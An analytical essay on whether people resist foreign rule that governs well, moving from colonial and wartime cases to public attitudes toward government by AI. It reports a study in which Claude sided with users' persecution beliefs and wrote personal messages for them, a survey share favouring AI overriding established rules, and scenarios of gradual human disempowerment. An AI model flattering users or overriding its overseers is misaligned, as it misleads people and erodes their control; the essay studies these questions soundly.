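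It would do more damage to the claim that self-rule is valuable in itself, because much of the support for that claim comes from reactions to invented cases. Most people feel something is wrong if France annexes Libya and governs it justly. If that feeling comes from a mechanism that treats every conqueror as a plunderer, it may not depend on whether France governs justly, and then it is poor evidence about conquerors who don't plunder. Philosophers call this a debunking argument, since it explains why people would have the feeling whether or not anything was wrong.

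Such arguments are easy to overuse. Evolution presumably also helped produce the feelings that pain is bad and that cheating is unfair, and hardly anyone gives those up on learning this. A debunker has to explain why the feeling about control in particular is unreliable. She can at least point out that the invented cases remove the danger the feeling evolved to guard against.

The account would strengthen one argument for self-rule. If people learned to dread outside rulers because outside rulers kept robbing them, their dread is evidence of how such rulers tend to behave, much as a village's refusal to eat a certain mushroom is evidence that it is poisonous. An outside ruler who promises to be different may be telling the truth, but so many before him have made the same promise that his subjects would be sensible to want further assurance.

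## Whether foreign rule that governs well is resisted

Subjects who distrust an outside ruler may still do nothing about it. Voting in a secret ballot takes half an hour and is usually safe, but someone who hides weapons or joins an illegal march may lose her job, her freedom or her life. A people could therefore vote nine to one for independence and still hardly resist if its rulers ignored the result.

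A single rebel is about as unlikely to decide a rebellion as a single voter is to decide a referendum, and if the rebellion succeeds, those who stayed at home become independent too. Someone who badly wants independence may therefore leave the fighting to others, and if everyone does so, nobody fights. Economists call this a collective action problem. Movements overcome it by organising. They hide and feed their members, tell them when to act together, and shame those who hang back. The political scientists Sambanis and Siroky point out that the usual debate over whether rebels act from greed or grievance leaves out their means.

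Even among organised movements, most do not turn to violence. *Political Exclusion, Lost Autonomy, and Escalating Conflict over Self-Determination* (Germann and Sambanis, 2020) covers 464 movements that sought self-rule for an ethnic group between 1945 and 2012. Two-thirds of them never became violent, and a tenth were violent in their first year.

Resistance is stronger evidence than a vote that people care a great deal about something, though it may not be self-rule itself. A lack of resistance is much weaker evidence of how much they care, because people who don't resist may be contented, frightened or disorganised.

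### Taiwan and Korea under Japan

The sociologist Michael Hechter argues in *Alien Rule* that people can come to accept foreign rule when it provides what they want from a government and treats them fairly. The book covers much more than colonies, and one chapter is about academic receivership, in which a university puts an outsider in charge of a department that cannot run itself. Anna Stilz would resent a dean merely for overruling her department, so she may disagree with Hechter about universities as well as empires.

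One of his main historical cases comes from an earlier article, *Resistance to alien rule in Taiwan and Korea* (Hechter, Matesan and Hale, 2009), which examines why Koreans resisted Japanese rule more than Taiwanese did. Japan took Taiwan from China in 1895, annexed Korea in 1910 and lost both in 1945. Taiwanese guerrillas fought for about seven years, and another large rising followed in 1915. But from 1921, Taiwan's leading politicians petitioned Tokyo fifteen times for a Taiwanese parliament within the empire. In Korea, perhaps a million people joined demonstrations for independence in the spring of 1919. Japanese forces killed hundreds of them by Japan's count and several thousand by Korean counts.

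Hechter and colleagues explain the difference by supply and demand. The supply of resisters grows when a foreign ruler strips native elites of authority and gives them little reason to collaborate. Demand for self-rule falls when the foreigners govern fairly and effectively. They conclude that resistance was weaker where elites had more opportunities and government was fairer, and strongest in the earliest phases of occupation.

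Only the demand half of this theory is about governing well. A ruler can buy off prominent families while treating everyone else badly, and Japan rewarded its Taiwanese allies with profitable licences to sell salt and opium. If those licences kept Taiwan quiet, the quiet is weak evidence of what ordinary Taiwanese thought of their government.

The two colonies also differed greatly before the Japanese arrived. One dynasty had ruled Korea for more than five hundred years, so Koreans lost a state of their own. Taiwan had been on the edge of a Chinese empire with a Manchu ruling family, so most Taiwanese exchanged one distant emperor for another. The Scholar's Stage's *Understanding Taiwanese Nationalism* points out that nationalism played little part in how that family governed. Korea had more than four times as many people, and its guerrillas could retreat across a land border into Manchuria.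 Its religious organisations covered most of the country. All 33 signatories of the 1919 declaration of independence were religious figures, and their congregations helped to spread the plans. With only two colonies and this many differences, nobody can tell how much fairness contributed.

Following one colony over time removes some of these differences. After 1919 Japan replaced its military police in Korea with civilian police and allowed Korean-language newspapers. As Hechter would expect, Koreans never again demonstrated on the scale of 1919 under Japanese rule. But Japan also enlarged the police force, and many leaders of the 1919 protests were in prison or exile, so Koreans may have become more frightened rather than more content.

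Cheering crowds met the Chinese troops who arrived in Taiwan in October 1945. Most Taiwanese shared ancestors with their new rulers, but officials from the mainland took the best posts and seized property while prices soared. People said that the dogs, meaning the Japanese, had gone and the pigs had come. In February 1947 the island rose in revolt, and the army killed between 18,000 and 28,000 people, by a later government estimate. Taiwanese evidently cared about more than their rulers' ancestry. The revolt supports Hechter's view that bad government provokes resistance. It is weaker support for his view that people accept good foreign government, because after fifty years apart many Taiwanese saw the mainlanders as foreigners too.

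British Hong Kong comes closer to a test of that view. Its government was competent by the 1970s, and its people made no serious attempt to drive the British out after the riots of 1967, although they could not directly elect any legislators until 1991. But in the early 1960s about half of them had been born elsewhere, mostly in mainland China, and many had come to escape the Communists. If the British had left, Hong Kong would probably have come under Beijing's rule rather than become independent. Its people's acceptance of British rule shows that people may prefer competent foreigners to a government they fear, even one of their own nationality.

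### The line across France

Comparing neighbouring villages that differ only in who governs them could show whether people resist foreigners more than their own officials. Ferwerda and Miller (2014), in *Political Devolution and Resistance to Foreign Rule*, thought they had found hundreds of such villages in wartime France. After the armistice of June 1940, Germany governed the north and the Atlantic coast directly and left most of the rest to a collaborating French government at Vichy. Ferwerda and Miller argued that the exact route of the line between the zones was arbitrary, so communes (the smallest units of French local government) just inside the German zone should have resembled those just outside it. A sudden change in resistance at the line would then show the effect of who governed.

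They found significantly less resistance on the Vichy side. They argue that this was because groups the Germans had given authority had less reason to fight, while violent resistance was greater in regions dominated by groups that Vichy shut out. On that account, resisters objected less to foreigners in general than to their own side's exclusion from power.

*Lines of Demarcation* (Kocher and Monteiro, 2016) offers the simpler explanation that the German side had more railways worth sabotaging. Three days before the armistice talks, Hitler gave his generals guidelines for the terms, and General Jodl drew the line on a map so as to keep two routes in German hands, one across central France from Belfort to Nantes and one from Tours to the Spanish border. Among the communes within 20 kilometres of the line, those on the German side had nearly three times as much double-track railway on average.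 In the four departments that Ferwerda and Miller studied, 78 per cent of the sabotage took place in the 17 per cent of communes that had a double-track line.

Kocher and Monteiro then compared like with like. The figures below use Ferwerda and Miller's own count of sabotage attacks within 20 kilometres of the line:

| Average attacks per commune | German side | Vichy side |
|---|---|---|
| With a double-track railway | 2.57 | 2.76 |
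| Without one | 0.10 | 0.15 |

On both sides, communes with a main railway line had many times more attacks than communes without one. With railways taken into account, the German side no longer has more sabotage, and the small remaining differences could easily be chance.

The dates of the attacks also make their locations poor evidence of who had governed the attackers. The Germans occupied the Vichy zone in November 1942 and abolished the line early in 1943, and only 32 of the 686 attacks with complete dates happened before then. Afterwards, a man from a village on the Vichy side could cycle a few kilometres and blow up a track on the other. More than half the recorded attacks came after the Allied landings in June 1944, when saboteurs were helping to keep German reinforcements away from Normandy.

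Ferwerda and Miller replied in 2015 that many local accidents had shaped the demarcation line. The French government's history site Chemins de mémoire reports in *La ligne de démarcation* that the occupiers regularly altered the line and that Vichy learned its exact route only at the end of 1941. Ferwerda and Miller also found that railway sabotage was still higher on the German side after they allowed for total track length, including single-track lines. Kocher and Monteiro answer that small adjustments did not move the strategic railways to the other side, and that single-track lines mostly served small towns and mattered little to an army. Their answer is convincing, since an army depends on its main lines.

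But they have not shown that it made no difference who governed. Among communes with a main railway within 5 kilometres of the line, those on the German side averaged 1.9 armed attacks on Germans and their collaborators, and those on the Vichy side averaged 0.4. There were only 27 such communes, so the gap could be due to chance, but it would be a large effect if it were real. The evidence on Vichy is too weak to settle whether it mattered who governed. It also can't show whether people resist foreign rule that governs well, since neither zone was governed well.

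France under German occupation shows how few people may resist even a brutal foreign ruler. The historian Robert Paxton estimated that about two per cent of French adults were active resisters. *Nationalism, Collaboration, and Resistance* (Kocher, Lawrence and Monteiro, 2018) argues that nationalism cannot explain who resisted, because collaborators were nationalists too. Right-wing nationalists expected Germany to win and used the occupation to persecute the French left, which drove some of their victims to resist. Consistent with this account, *Political Violence during the German Occupation of France 1940-44* (Monteiro and Kocher) reports a preliminary finding that the intensity of both German repression and French resistance in a locality depended on how common political extremists of the left and right were there.

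Nationalism is still relevant. If it is widespread, it cannot explain why resistance began in one particular place, but resistance might not have begun there without it. A forecast of resistance therefore needs to include more than how people feel about foreigners. In February 1943, for instance, Vichy began drafting young men to work in Germany. Many who might have stayed out of the war now had to choose between working in a German factory and hiding in the hills, and some of those who hid joined the armed resistance. They had not necessarily become more patriotic since January, but the consequences of obeying had become much worse.

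### Asking for equality first

In France's colonies, some later leaders of independence movements first asked to be treated as French. In 1936 the Algerian politician Ferhat Abbas wrote that he had looked for an Algerian nation in history and even in the cemeteries, and had not found one. That year the French government proposed giving full political rights to just over 20,000 of Algeria's roughly six million Muslims. European settlers were furious, and the proposal never came to a vote. By 1943 Abbas was demanding an Algerian state, and in 1958 he became president of the rebels' provisional government.

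The political scientist Adria Lawrence finds that movements for political equality came first in much of the French empire, and that within twenty years movements for independence had replaced them in most territories. She argues that nationalism became dominant because France refused reform, and that where it did grant political rights, its subjects chose further integration. Martinique, Guadeloupe, Réunion and French Guiana became French departments in 1946, at the request of their own deputies, and they are still part of France.

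France may, however, have granted equality where it expected loyalty. It had held those four territories since the seventeenth century, and they had no earlier state that their people wanted to restore. They were also too small to threaten anybody in Paris, but in 1946 the former prime minister Édouard Herriot warned that equal votes for the whole empire would make France the colony of its former colonies. So the contrast between Martinique and Algeria may owe as much to their histories as to how France treated them.

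Caution may also explain why the early reformers didn't demand independence. A man who demanded it in the 1930s could go to prison, so a prudent nationalist might ask for the vote and not mention independence. This may be true of some reformers, but it doesn't fit Abbas very well. He could have stayed out of prison without claiming that he had searched even the cemeteries for an Algerian nation and found none.

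The historian Frederick Cooper has told a similar story about French West Africa. After a 1946 law made all its inhabitants French citizens, leaders such as Léopold Senghor of Senegal sought equality within a federation or confederation that would include France. Trade unions argued that citizens doing the same work should get the same wages and family allowances. The argument was effective and expensive for France, which in 1956 began to hand responsibility for local budgets to elected African governments. Strikers then had to make their demands to African ministers. In 1958 every territory except Guinea voted to stay in a community with France, yet all of them were independent by the end of 1960. On Cooper's account, most of these leaders settled for separate nation-states after France was unwilling to grant full equality and the Africans failed to agree on a federation.

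Like the Puerto Ricans who vote for statehood, these leaders wanted self-rule within a larger state. Their demands therefore count against the idea that every people wants a state of its own. But they are also hard to reconcile with Hechter's view, because Abbas and Senghor asked for equal standing as well as better results. A well-run colony that kept denying them equality would not have met their demands.

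### Losing powers once held

Historical cases can be chosen to suit an argument, so it helps to look at a large number of groups. Germann and Sambanis combined their list of movements with records of which ethnic groups were represented in their country's government and which had lost autonomy or independence since 1800. They could match 289 of the 464 movements to these records. They asked two questions about each group in each year: whether it started a peaceful movement for self-rule, and whether an existing peaceful movement turned violent. The raw yearly rates were:

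| Situation of the group | Starts a peaceful movement | Peaceful movement turns violent |
|---|---|---|
| Lost autonomy in the previous two years | 7.6% | 20.3% |
| Did not | 0.8% | 2.2% |
| Lost autonomy at some time since 1800 | 1.2% | 2.8% |
| Never did | 0.4% | 1.3% |
| Excluded from central government | 1.0% | 2.5% |
| Represented in it | 0.4% | 1.8% |

Lost autonomy remained a strong predictor of new movements after controlling for wealth, democracy, group size and other differences, and a recent loss was the strongest predictor of all. Exclusion from central government predicted new movements less strongly and less reliably, but it reliably predicted that existing movements would turn violent. An old loss of autonomy did not reliably predict violence.

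Germann and Sambanis suggest that excluded groups often want seats in the cabinet more than a state of their own. But once such a group has a separatist movement, it has few peaceful ways to get what it wants, because nobody in government represents it. A government that has just taken away a group's autonomy has also shown that its promises are unreliable. The difference between recent and old losses of autonomy may mean that resentment fades with time, which would partly fit the idea that people get used to outside rulers. However, groups that lost autonomy generations ago still start peaceful movements more often than others.

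The high rates for recent losses rest on few cases, with only 14 movements turning violent in 69 yearly observations. Governments also tend to take autonomy away from groups they already regard as troublesome. Kosovo's Albanians had held mass protests in 1981, eight years before Serbia removed most of their province's autonomy, so some of the conflict that followed might have happened anyway. The data also do not record whether each group's rulers governed it fairly or competently, which is what Hechter's theory is about.

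Cuffe and Siroky compared 347 ethnic groups in 103 countries between 1960 and 2003, and also found that lost autonomy was the strongest predictor of secession. Groups that had never had autonomy were the least likely to try to secede, even less likely than those that still had it. Cuffe and Siroky attribute this to groups that have governed themselves being more likely to have the capacity to organise.

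### Why outsiders need not be resisted

Groups that had never been autonomous tried to secede least often, though they lacked self-rule as much as any other group. This is the strongest evidence here against the view that people resist simply because they lack self-rule. A recent loss of powers is a better predictor, and exclusion from government helps predict whether a peaceful dispute will become a war. The capacity to organise matters throughout, whether it came from Korea's congregations or from the party that delivered Guinea's No vote. Ukraine in 2022 cannot show which condition matters most, because all of them were present: an invader was trying to take away powers Ukrainians held, they could expect no say under its rule, and they already had an army.

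How much the visibility of foreign rulers matters is less clear. Isaiah Berlin would expect people to feel insulted every day by the sight of a foreign policeman, so foreigners who rule through local officials should meet less resistance. In Chechnya, the political scientist Jason Lyall compared villages that Russian soldiers had searched for rebels with similar villages that pro-Russian Chechens had searched. Rebel attacks fell by about 40 per cent more after the Chechen searches. But Lyall tentatively suggests that this was because Chechen soldiers knew who the rebels were and could threaten their neighbours more believably. If so, using Chechen soldiers reduced resistance by making it more dangerous, and the villagers may have felt no less insulted.

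Good government probably does reduce resistance, since people who are safe and fairly treated have less to gain by rebelling and more to lose. We cannot tell from the evidence whether people would accept good government if outsiders kept all the power, because foreign rulers who governed comparatively well often gave local people offices and some say, and those who shared no power were seldom fair. A ruler who was fair in everything except sharing power would test Hechter's view against Berlin's. Hechter would expect the ruler's subjects to accept him in time, while Berlin would expect many of them to go on resenting him, whether or not they acted on it.

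## Whether people would resist government by AI that made them better off

An AI government could be a kind of ruler that has hardly ever existed, one that is fair in everything except sharing power. Suppose AI systems set a country's taxes, award its benefits, sentence its offenders and write its laws, and no voter or minister can overrule them. After ten years, nearly everyone agrees that they are richer, healthier and safer than before and that the courts make fewer mistakes. They judge this by their own standards, which the AI systems have done nothing to change.

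A woman who wants self-rule may count losing it as a harm. If she is still better off overall, the AI has already made up for that loss, and it would be odd for her to resist. So we should ask whether people would resist if they were better off in every respect except self-rule.

### What each motive predicts

Let G be what she gains each year from the AI's better decisions, and let b be the direct value of self-rule, as before. She may also fear that whoever controls the AI will turn it against people like her. Call the loss she would then suffer L, and the chance of it in any year p. She wants human government back if:

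b + pL > G

Someone who only wanted policies that suit her has no b, and if she expects the good policies to last, she has no pL either, so she accepts the AI as soon as it governs better than people did. Someone who values self-rule for itself objects to the AI no matter who runs it or how well it governs. A large enough gain will still outweigh her objection, unless she would not give up self-rule for any gain. Isaiah Berlin's account of recognition adds a fourth motive, the wish for rulers one can identify with.

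| What people want | As the AI governs better | When they learn who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rule for itself | They go on objecting, unless the gain is worth more to them than self-rule | Little changes, since they do not control it themselves |
| Policies that suit them | Their objections fade | Nothing changes while the policies stay good |
| Protection from rival groups | Their objections fade only if they expect good treatment to last | This decides the matter |
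| Rulers they identify with | Little changes | They accept it if they come to see it as theirs |

Suppose the AI is worth £2,000 a year to each of two neighbours. The first values self-rule at £500 a year and sees a 4 per cent chance each year of losing £50,000 to whoever controls the AI. That adds an expected loss of £2,000, for a total of £2,500, so she wants human government back. The second has no such fear but values self-rule at £2,500 a year, so she wants it back too. If outside auditors and a working off switch cut the first woman's estimate of the danger to 1 per cent, her total falls to £1,000 and she accepts the AI, while her neighbour still refuses. A pollster who asked them only before these changes would have recorded the same answer from both. Telling them apart requires changing who controls the AI while keeping its decisions the same.

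Wanting human government back is also different from fighting for it, which takes organisation as well as a motive.

### How AI differs from a foreign ruler

An AI is not a people. It has no settlers who want land and no homeland to send the taxes to. If people dread outside rulers because such rulers usually robbed them, much of the reason for dread is gone. So is one of the insults. Colonial subjects saw another people placed above them, whereas an AI that governs everyone need not rank any group below another. (It may still treat them all as children, which was Kant's complaint about paternalism.)

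But somebody builds the AI, owns the computers it runs on and can change its instructions. If a small country buys its system from an American or Chinese company, its citizens may see this as another form of foreign rule. If a ministry run by the party that won the last election maintains the system, the losing party's supporters may likewise see it as rule by their opponents.

Foreign rulers are also easy to notice, while an AI could govern through the existing tax office and courts, with a human official still signing each decision. People might still regard parliament as their own years after its members had stopped changing what the AI drafted. Even those who value self-rule for itself might then not resist, because they would not think they had lost it.

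Groups are most likely to start movements for self-rule soon after losing their autonomy, and annexation takes it away on a known date. AI would probably take over one office at a time, so a country that lost its powers over thirty years might never have a clear moment of loss to prompt such a movement. The benefits of AI would be easy to see, for instance if tax refunds arrived in a day, but so were the railways that foreign rulers built and often cited as a benefit of their rule.

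Finally, people may be unable to return to human government. Former colonies could staff their ministries with their own graduates or hire foreigners. After fifty years of government by AI, there might be no experienced judges or tax inspectors to hire, and a strike would do little harm to a state that no longer needed anyone's labour. Someone who foresees this has a reason to resist early, even if she likes the results so far, because she would otherwise give up the chance to change her mind. People who came to want human government back later might see no way to get it, so a lack of protest after fifty years would be poor evidence that people were content.

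### Choosing between a person and an algorithm

When people must leave a decision to someone else, they often prefer a machine to a person. *Ruled by robots* (Chugunova and Luhan, 2024) tested this with 212 people, nearly all students, from the University of Hamburg's volunteer pool. Participants earned tokens by tossing a coin, counting zeros and solving a puzzle. They were then paired, and a third party could redistribute each pair's tokens. Each participant chose whether the third party would be a person or an algorithm. If the two disagreed, one of their choices was picked at random.

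The person was a stranger who received a flat fee and was told to decide fairly. The algorithm drew on a survey of 506 people in Britain and Germany. For example, if 76 per cent of them would have left a certain set of earnings alone, the algorithm did so with a probability of 76 per cent.

Participants picked the algorithm in about 64 per cent of choices. Some of them also knew which of two paintings the human decider preferred. In Henri Tajfel's experiments, a bond as slight as a shared taste led schoolboys to favour their own group. Here it made no difference, and 63 per cent chose the algorithm even when the decider shared their taste in paintings and the other player did not.

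This counts a little against the idea that people want one of their own in charge, though a shared taste in paintings is a much weaker bond than a shared nation. It is much weaker evidence about self-rule, because neither option let participants decide for themselves, so they gave up no control by choosing the algorithm. In a sense the algorithm was also the more democratic option, since it followed the opinions of several hundred people and the stranger followed only his own.

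Participants were then slightly less satisfied with the algorithm's decisions than with the human ones, even after accounting for what they received. They reacted worst to decisions that followed no consistent principle of fairness, which made up 13 per cent of the algorithm's decisions and 3 per cent of the humans'. People can evidently choose a machine in advance and still like its decisions less than a human's.

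Other experiments tested whether people would hand over their own decisions. *Rise of the machines* (Candrian and Scherer, 2022) reports three studies in which people were more willing to delegate decisions to an AI than to another person, especially when they stood to lose something. Explaining how the decision would be made increased delegation to humans but not to AI. *Trusting machines with morality* (Hüholt and Szech, 2026) reports two experiments in which 5,639 participants faced a real moral decision. They also delegated more often when they could delegate to an AI than when they could delegate to a person.

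Someone who values control for itself should mind losing it to a machine as much as to a neighbour. These participants apparently did not, which fits better with the view that people guard control against others who have purposes of their own. They may also have thought the AI more competent, or felt less embarrassed about passing it an unpleasant choice. And someone who delegates one decision still controls who makes it. A man who lets an app choose his route to work can ignore it tomorrow, but he could not ignore an AI that set his taxes.

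### What people would hand over

People are much more guarded about AI in government. *Democracy by algorithm?* (Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara, 2025) reports a November 2024 survey in which 990 people in Britain and 2,117 in Japan rated their support for AI in parliament from 1 (no support at all) to 5 (complete support).

| Average support | Britain | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| AI helping members of parliament to decide better | 2.12 | 2.48 |
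| AI or robots deciding instead of politicians | 1.40 | 2.21 |

Nearly four in five Britons rejected the second idea outright. In Japan, people who trusted the government more were slightly more willing to let AI decide, and in Britain trust made no clear difference. If people mainly wanted decisions that suited them, those who trusted their government least should have been the most eager to replace it. Perhaps people who distrust politicians also distrust any AI that politicians would install.

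Other studies also find that people welcome AI's help but refuse to let it replace human decision-makers. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of studies of public opinion, describes a German experiment by Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich in which people considered decisions by AI alone illegitimate but objected less when AI supported human decision-makers. *How do citizens perceive the use of Artificial Intelligence in public sector decisions?* (Haesevoets, Verschuere and Van Severen, 2024) reports the same pattern in three British studies. People wanted AI to have considerably less weight than politicians, citizens or human experts, and accepted it more readily in decisions where ideology mattered less.

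People would still give AI some weight in government decisions. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which more than 60 per cent approved of an arrangement that gave AI 25 per cent of the weight in a decision and politicians 75 per cent. If the weights work like votes, the AI would decide the outcome whenever the politicians' majority was smaller than two-thirds, as it nearly always is in most parliaments. For example, if the politicians split 60 to 40, the majority has 45 per cent of the total weight and the minority 30, so the AI can side with the minority and win with 55. People who approved of the arrangement may have thought the AI would only advise.

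Many people also think AI would govern better. The Collective Intelligence Project, which studies public involvement in decisions about AI, surveyed 1,103 people in 69 countries for the ninth round of its Global Dialogues. Of these, 36.6 per cent agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their elected representatives. Tech and Social Cohesion's *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders* gives nearly 38 per cent for an earlier round, so opinion has hardly changed. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI* gives 58 per cent for local representatives. That gap is so large that either the wording matters a great deal or one of the numbers is wrong. The same review reports that 28 per cent said an AI should override established rules or authorities if it calculated a better outcome.

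People may believe that AI would make better decisions and still refuse to let it. They are then either attached to self-rule or afraid of what might follow, but few of the surveys include a question that would show which. In the ninth round, participants strongly preferred AI to human help for understanding issues and making up their own minds. We would expect this of people who want better decisions but also want to make those decisions themselves.

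*Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2025) reports the experiment closest to the case of a beneficial AI government. In it, 1,198 people in Britain read short descriptions of how the state handles taxes, welfare claims and bail. Some read about human officials, and others about AI that did the same work with clear benefits. A third group read about those benefits along with one of three drawbacks: the state could no longer manage without the AI, nobody could see how it decided, or people could not effectively challenge its decisions.

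Readers who read only about the benefits of AI trusted the government more than those who read about human officials (3.71 against 3.21). They also felt a greater loss of control, by about a third of a point on a seven-point scale. Both reactions occurred in all three areas, so people seem to have noticed a loss of control even when nobody mentioned one, and to have trusted the government more anyway.

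Among people who read about AI's drawbacks, the feeling of lost control rose from 4.14 with human officials to around 5.4, trust fell below its original level, and about two-thirds or more wanted the state to use less AI. Reading about dependence had as strong an effect as reading about secrecy. But the comparison is a little unfair to AI, because nobody read about the faults of human officials, who can also be secretive and hard to challenge. Reading about those faults might have lowered trust just as much.

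The three drawbacks all concern what happens if something goes wrong, so the result supports the fearful neighbour's reasoning more than the proud one's. Another British experiment supports the same conclusion. In *Citizens' acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services*, Horvath, James and colleagues (2025) asked people about AI that processes applications for permits such as immigration visas. As Pickering and colleagues summarise the results, support rose when the system was accurate and open and allowed appeals, and fell when private companies, which might profit, were involved.

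### People who would rather not govern

Older research also gives reason to doubt that people would fight for a say in government. In *Stealth Democracy* (2002), the political scientists John Hibbing and Elizabeth Theiss-Morse argued that most Americans have little wish to take part in politics and dislike watching it. In their 1998 national survey, 86 per cent agreed that elected officials should stop talking and take action. Thirty-one per cent thought the government would run better if it left decisions to unelected, independent experts, and 32 per cent said the same of successful business people.

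On their account, Americans object chiefly to decision-makers who profit from their decisions, and would happily leave government to people who understood them and had nothing to gain. An AI with no salary, donors or career might seem to have nothing to gain, at least to people who overlooked what its owners could gain from its decisions.

But two-thirds of Americans did not choose the experts. Hibbing and Theiss-Morse put "stealth" in their title because they thought people wanted democratic procedures to stay out of sight but available, so that they could step in if their rulers began to serve themselves. People could not do this under an AI government that nobody could dismiss.

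People may also be avoiding politics as it is currently practised. Michael Neblo and his colleagues reported in 2010 that Americans fed up with ordinary politics were often the most willing to accept a real offer to join a discussion with their member of Congress. Few people want any single group to rule alone. Haesevoets, Verschuere and Roets (2025), in *People's preferred balance between politicians, citizens, and experts in policy-making decisions*, found that people wanted all three involved, in shares that depended on the circumstances.

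### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that an AI system called Diella would become minister for public procurement and make government contracts free of corruption. Diella had started that January as an assistant on a website where Albanians apply for official documents. Opposition members protested loudly during a video address to parliament by its avatar, a woman in traditional dress.

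They called the appointment unconstitutional and said it would hide corruption rather than end it. The president's decree had left Rama responsible for the new minister. Reuters quoted one Albanian who predicted on Facebook that even Diella would be corrupted. In December, a court ordered house arrest for the head of the state agency that had developed Diella, while prosecutors investigated whether officials there had rigged contracts.

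The argument in Albania was mostly about the people behind the AI. It was a weak test of attachment to self-rule, because the Albanian public had never decided who won government contracts, and many thought crooks did. The public loses little when an AI replaces a distrusted official in a narrow task, but would lose much more if one replaced parliament.

AI candidates have given voters a more direct choice. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* lists several, in places including New Zealand, Russia, Denmark and Japan, and notes that they received more publicity than votes. An "AI mayor" stood repeatedly in Tama, a Tokyo suburb of 150,000 people, and its support fell from one election to the next, to 516 votes in 2022. But fringe candidates usually lose, and in 2022 few voters had reason to think a computer could run a city.

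### Losing control a little at a time

An election or a minister's appointment gives people something to oppose. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humans could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state without any such event, and without any AI trying to seize power. States have had to consider what their citizens want partly because they needed them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does the work and produces the revenue, states have less reason to consider this, and institutions may drift away from what people want.

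People could drift into government by AI even if every one of them valued self-rule. In an invented example, a country has 100 equal towns, and a town that hands its decisions to an AI saves each of its residents £100. Doing so also closes a training ground for human officials, which makes it a little harder for anyone in the country to take control back. Everyone in the country would pay £2 to prevent that. The town's own residents still gain £98 each, so they vote for the AI. If all 100 towns do the same, each person gains £100 but loses the equivalent of £200. Everyone would then have preferred that no town had started, even though nobody misjudged anything.

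If people handed government over to AI gradually, one town at a time, that would be poor evidence that they did not value self-rule, because nobody would have chosen the overall result. A vote for independence is likewise poor evidence that people do value self-rule.

Joshua Krook's *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) describes a future that goes well for people, unlike the one that worries Kulveit and his colleagues. The AI is benevolent and makes better decisions than humans do, so people ask it what to eat, whom to marry and how to vote, and gradually lose the ability to manage without it. Krook compares this to a conservatorship, in which a court appoints a guardian to run an adult's affairs. He expects little resistance, because anyone who insisted on choosing for herself would have a worse life.

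Krook also holds that no reward can make up for the loss of autonomy. If people felt this as strongly as he does, they would be unlikely to give it up for something as minor as a better playlist. He can reply that they don't see what they are giving up, or that autonomy is valuable whether or not anyone values it. But then his forecast depends on people valuing self-rule less than he thinks they should.

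In the Pew Research Center's *Expert essays on human agency and digital life*, the forecaster Paul Saffo expects the managers of AI systems to leave people "just enough agency to keep you from noticing your captivity". In his version, humans would secretly be in charge. This arrangement would be unstable if the public found out, since nothing is more likely to provoke people than control by a hidden group.

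Others expect people to object. Wuttke and colleagues predict "failure by success", in which AI works well at first, governments use it more widely, and the public then notices that it can neither understand the system nor do without it. Pickering and colleagues warn of a backlash if parliaments move faster than public opinion, and cite Brexit as an example of what happens when governments set aside the public's concerns because the experts' arguments seem compelling. There is some evidence that people are becoming warier. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) asked people how acceptable it would be for an AI to make various decisions, and found less acceptance in its second survey, after tools such as ChatGPT had become common, than in its first.

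Both camps expect governments to come to depend on AI, but they disagree about whether people will notice and organise while they can still do something about it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of the gradual scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted technical progress. Public opposition could interrupt that progress, as protest and regulation slowed the building of nuclear power stations in several countries.

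Private use of AI gives an early indication of whether people mind giving up their own judgement. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study from the AI company Anthropic and academic co-authors, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude. The study looked for signs that a conversation might weaken a person's grip on reality or on her own values and decisions. In some conversations, Claude agreed with users who believed that others were persecuting them, or passed firm moral judgement on someone after hearing only the user's side. In others, it wrote entire personal messages that users seemed to send unchanged.

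Severe cases occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, but that could still mean up to 1,500 in the sample. They were more common in conversations about relationships and other personal matters. The potential for disempowerment rose over time, and users gave higher ratings to conversations where it was greater.

That last finding gives only limited support to the view that people would hand over control without minding. A man who thanks an AI for writing his apology to his wife does not seem to feel he has lost anything, but he may have liked being told that he was right, rather than being relieved of a decision. The study also measured the potential for harm in single conversations, and did not follow people to see whether they later regretted them. And nobody was governing these users, who could stop using the AI whenever they liked.

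Some specialists seem to doubt that people would be better off handing decisions to AI. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *'Supercooperation'* page describes a workshop on AI and democracy where 57 participants voted on 33 statements. They disagreed most with the prediction that by 2036 humans would be better off leaving decisions to AI agents because people do not know what they want. Some may have objected only to the insulting reason, and not to the claim that people would be better off.

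### Whether resistance would be justified

People might be wrong to resist such a government, as some have been wrong to resist vaccination, or they might accept it happily and give up something they should have kept.

One argument against resisting is that it would harm people. If human judges wrongly imprison 200 more people a year than the AI would, those 200 can fairly ask why they should be imprisoned so that others can feel in charge. The philosopher Richard Arneson has long argued that democracy is justified only by its results, and on that view a system with better results should replace it. Joseph Raz made a related argument about authority in general in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). He argued that an authority is normally legitimate over someone if following it would lead her to act better, by the reasons that already apply to her, than relying on her own judgement would. But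 he excepted matters in which deciding for oneself is more important than deciding well. Much of the disagreement about AI government is over whether a people's laws are such a matter.

In the lecture *Governing the Algorithmic City* (2024), the philosopher Seth Lazar argues that benevolent authoritarianism is still authoritarian even when it follows proper procedures. He holds that power over a community needs that community's authority, and that its members do not govern themselves if they cannot hold the decision-maker to account. David Estlund makes a similar point about experts in *Democratic Authority* (2008), where he imagines someone answering them, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?"

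These arguments do not rule out all government by AI. A people could vote to let an AI set interest rates or prison sentences, watch how it did, and take the power back if they disliked the results. They would then have authorised the AI much as they authorise a central bank. The objection applies fully only when the people cannot reverse the decision. John Stuart Mill thought that freedom did not include the right to sell oneself into slavery, because the sale would end the freedom that justified letting a person choose. A nation that voted for permanent government by AI would face the same objection, and it would also be deciding for people not yet born.

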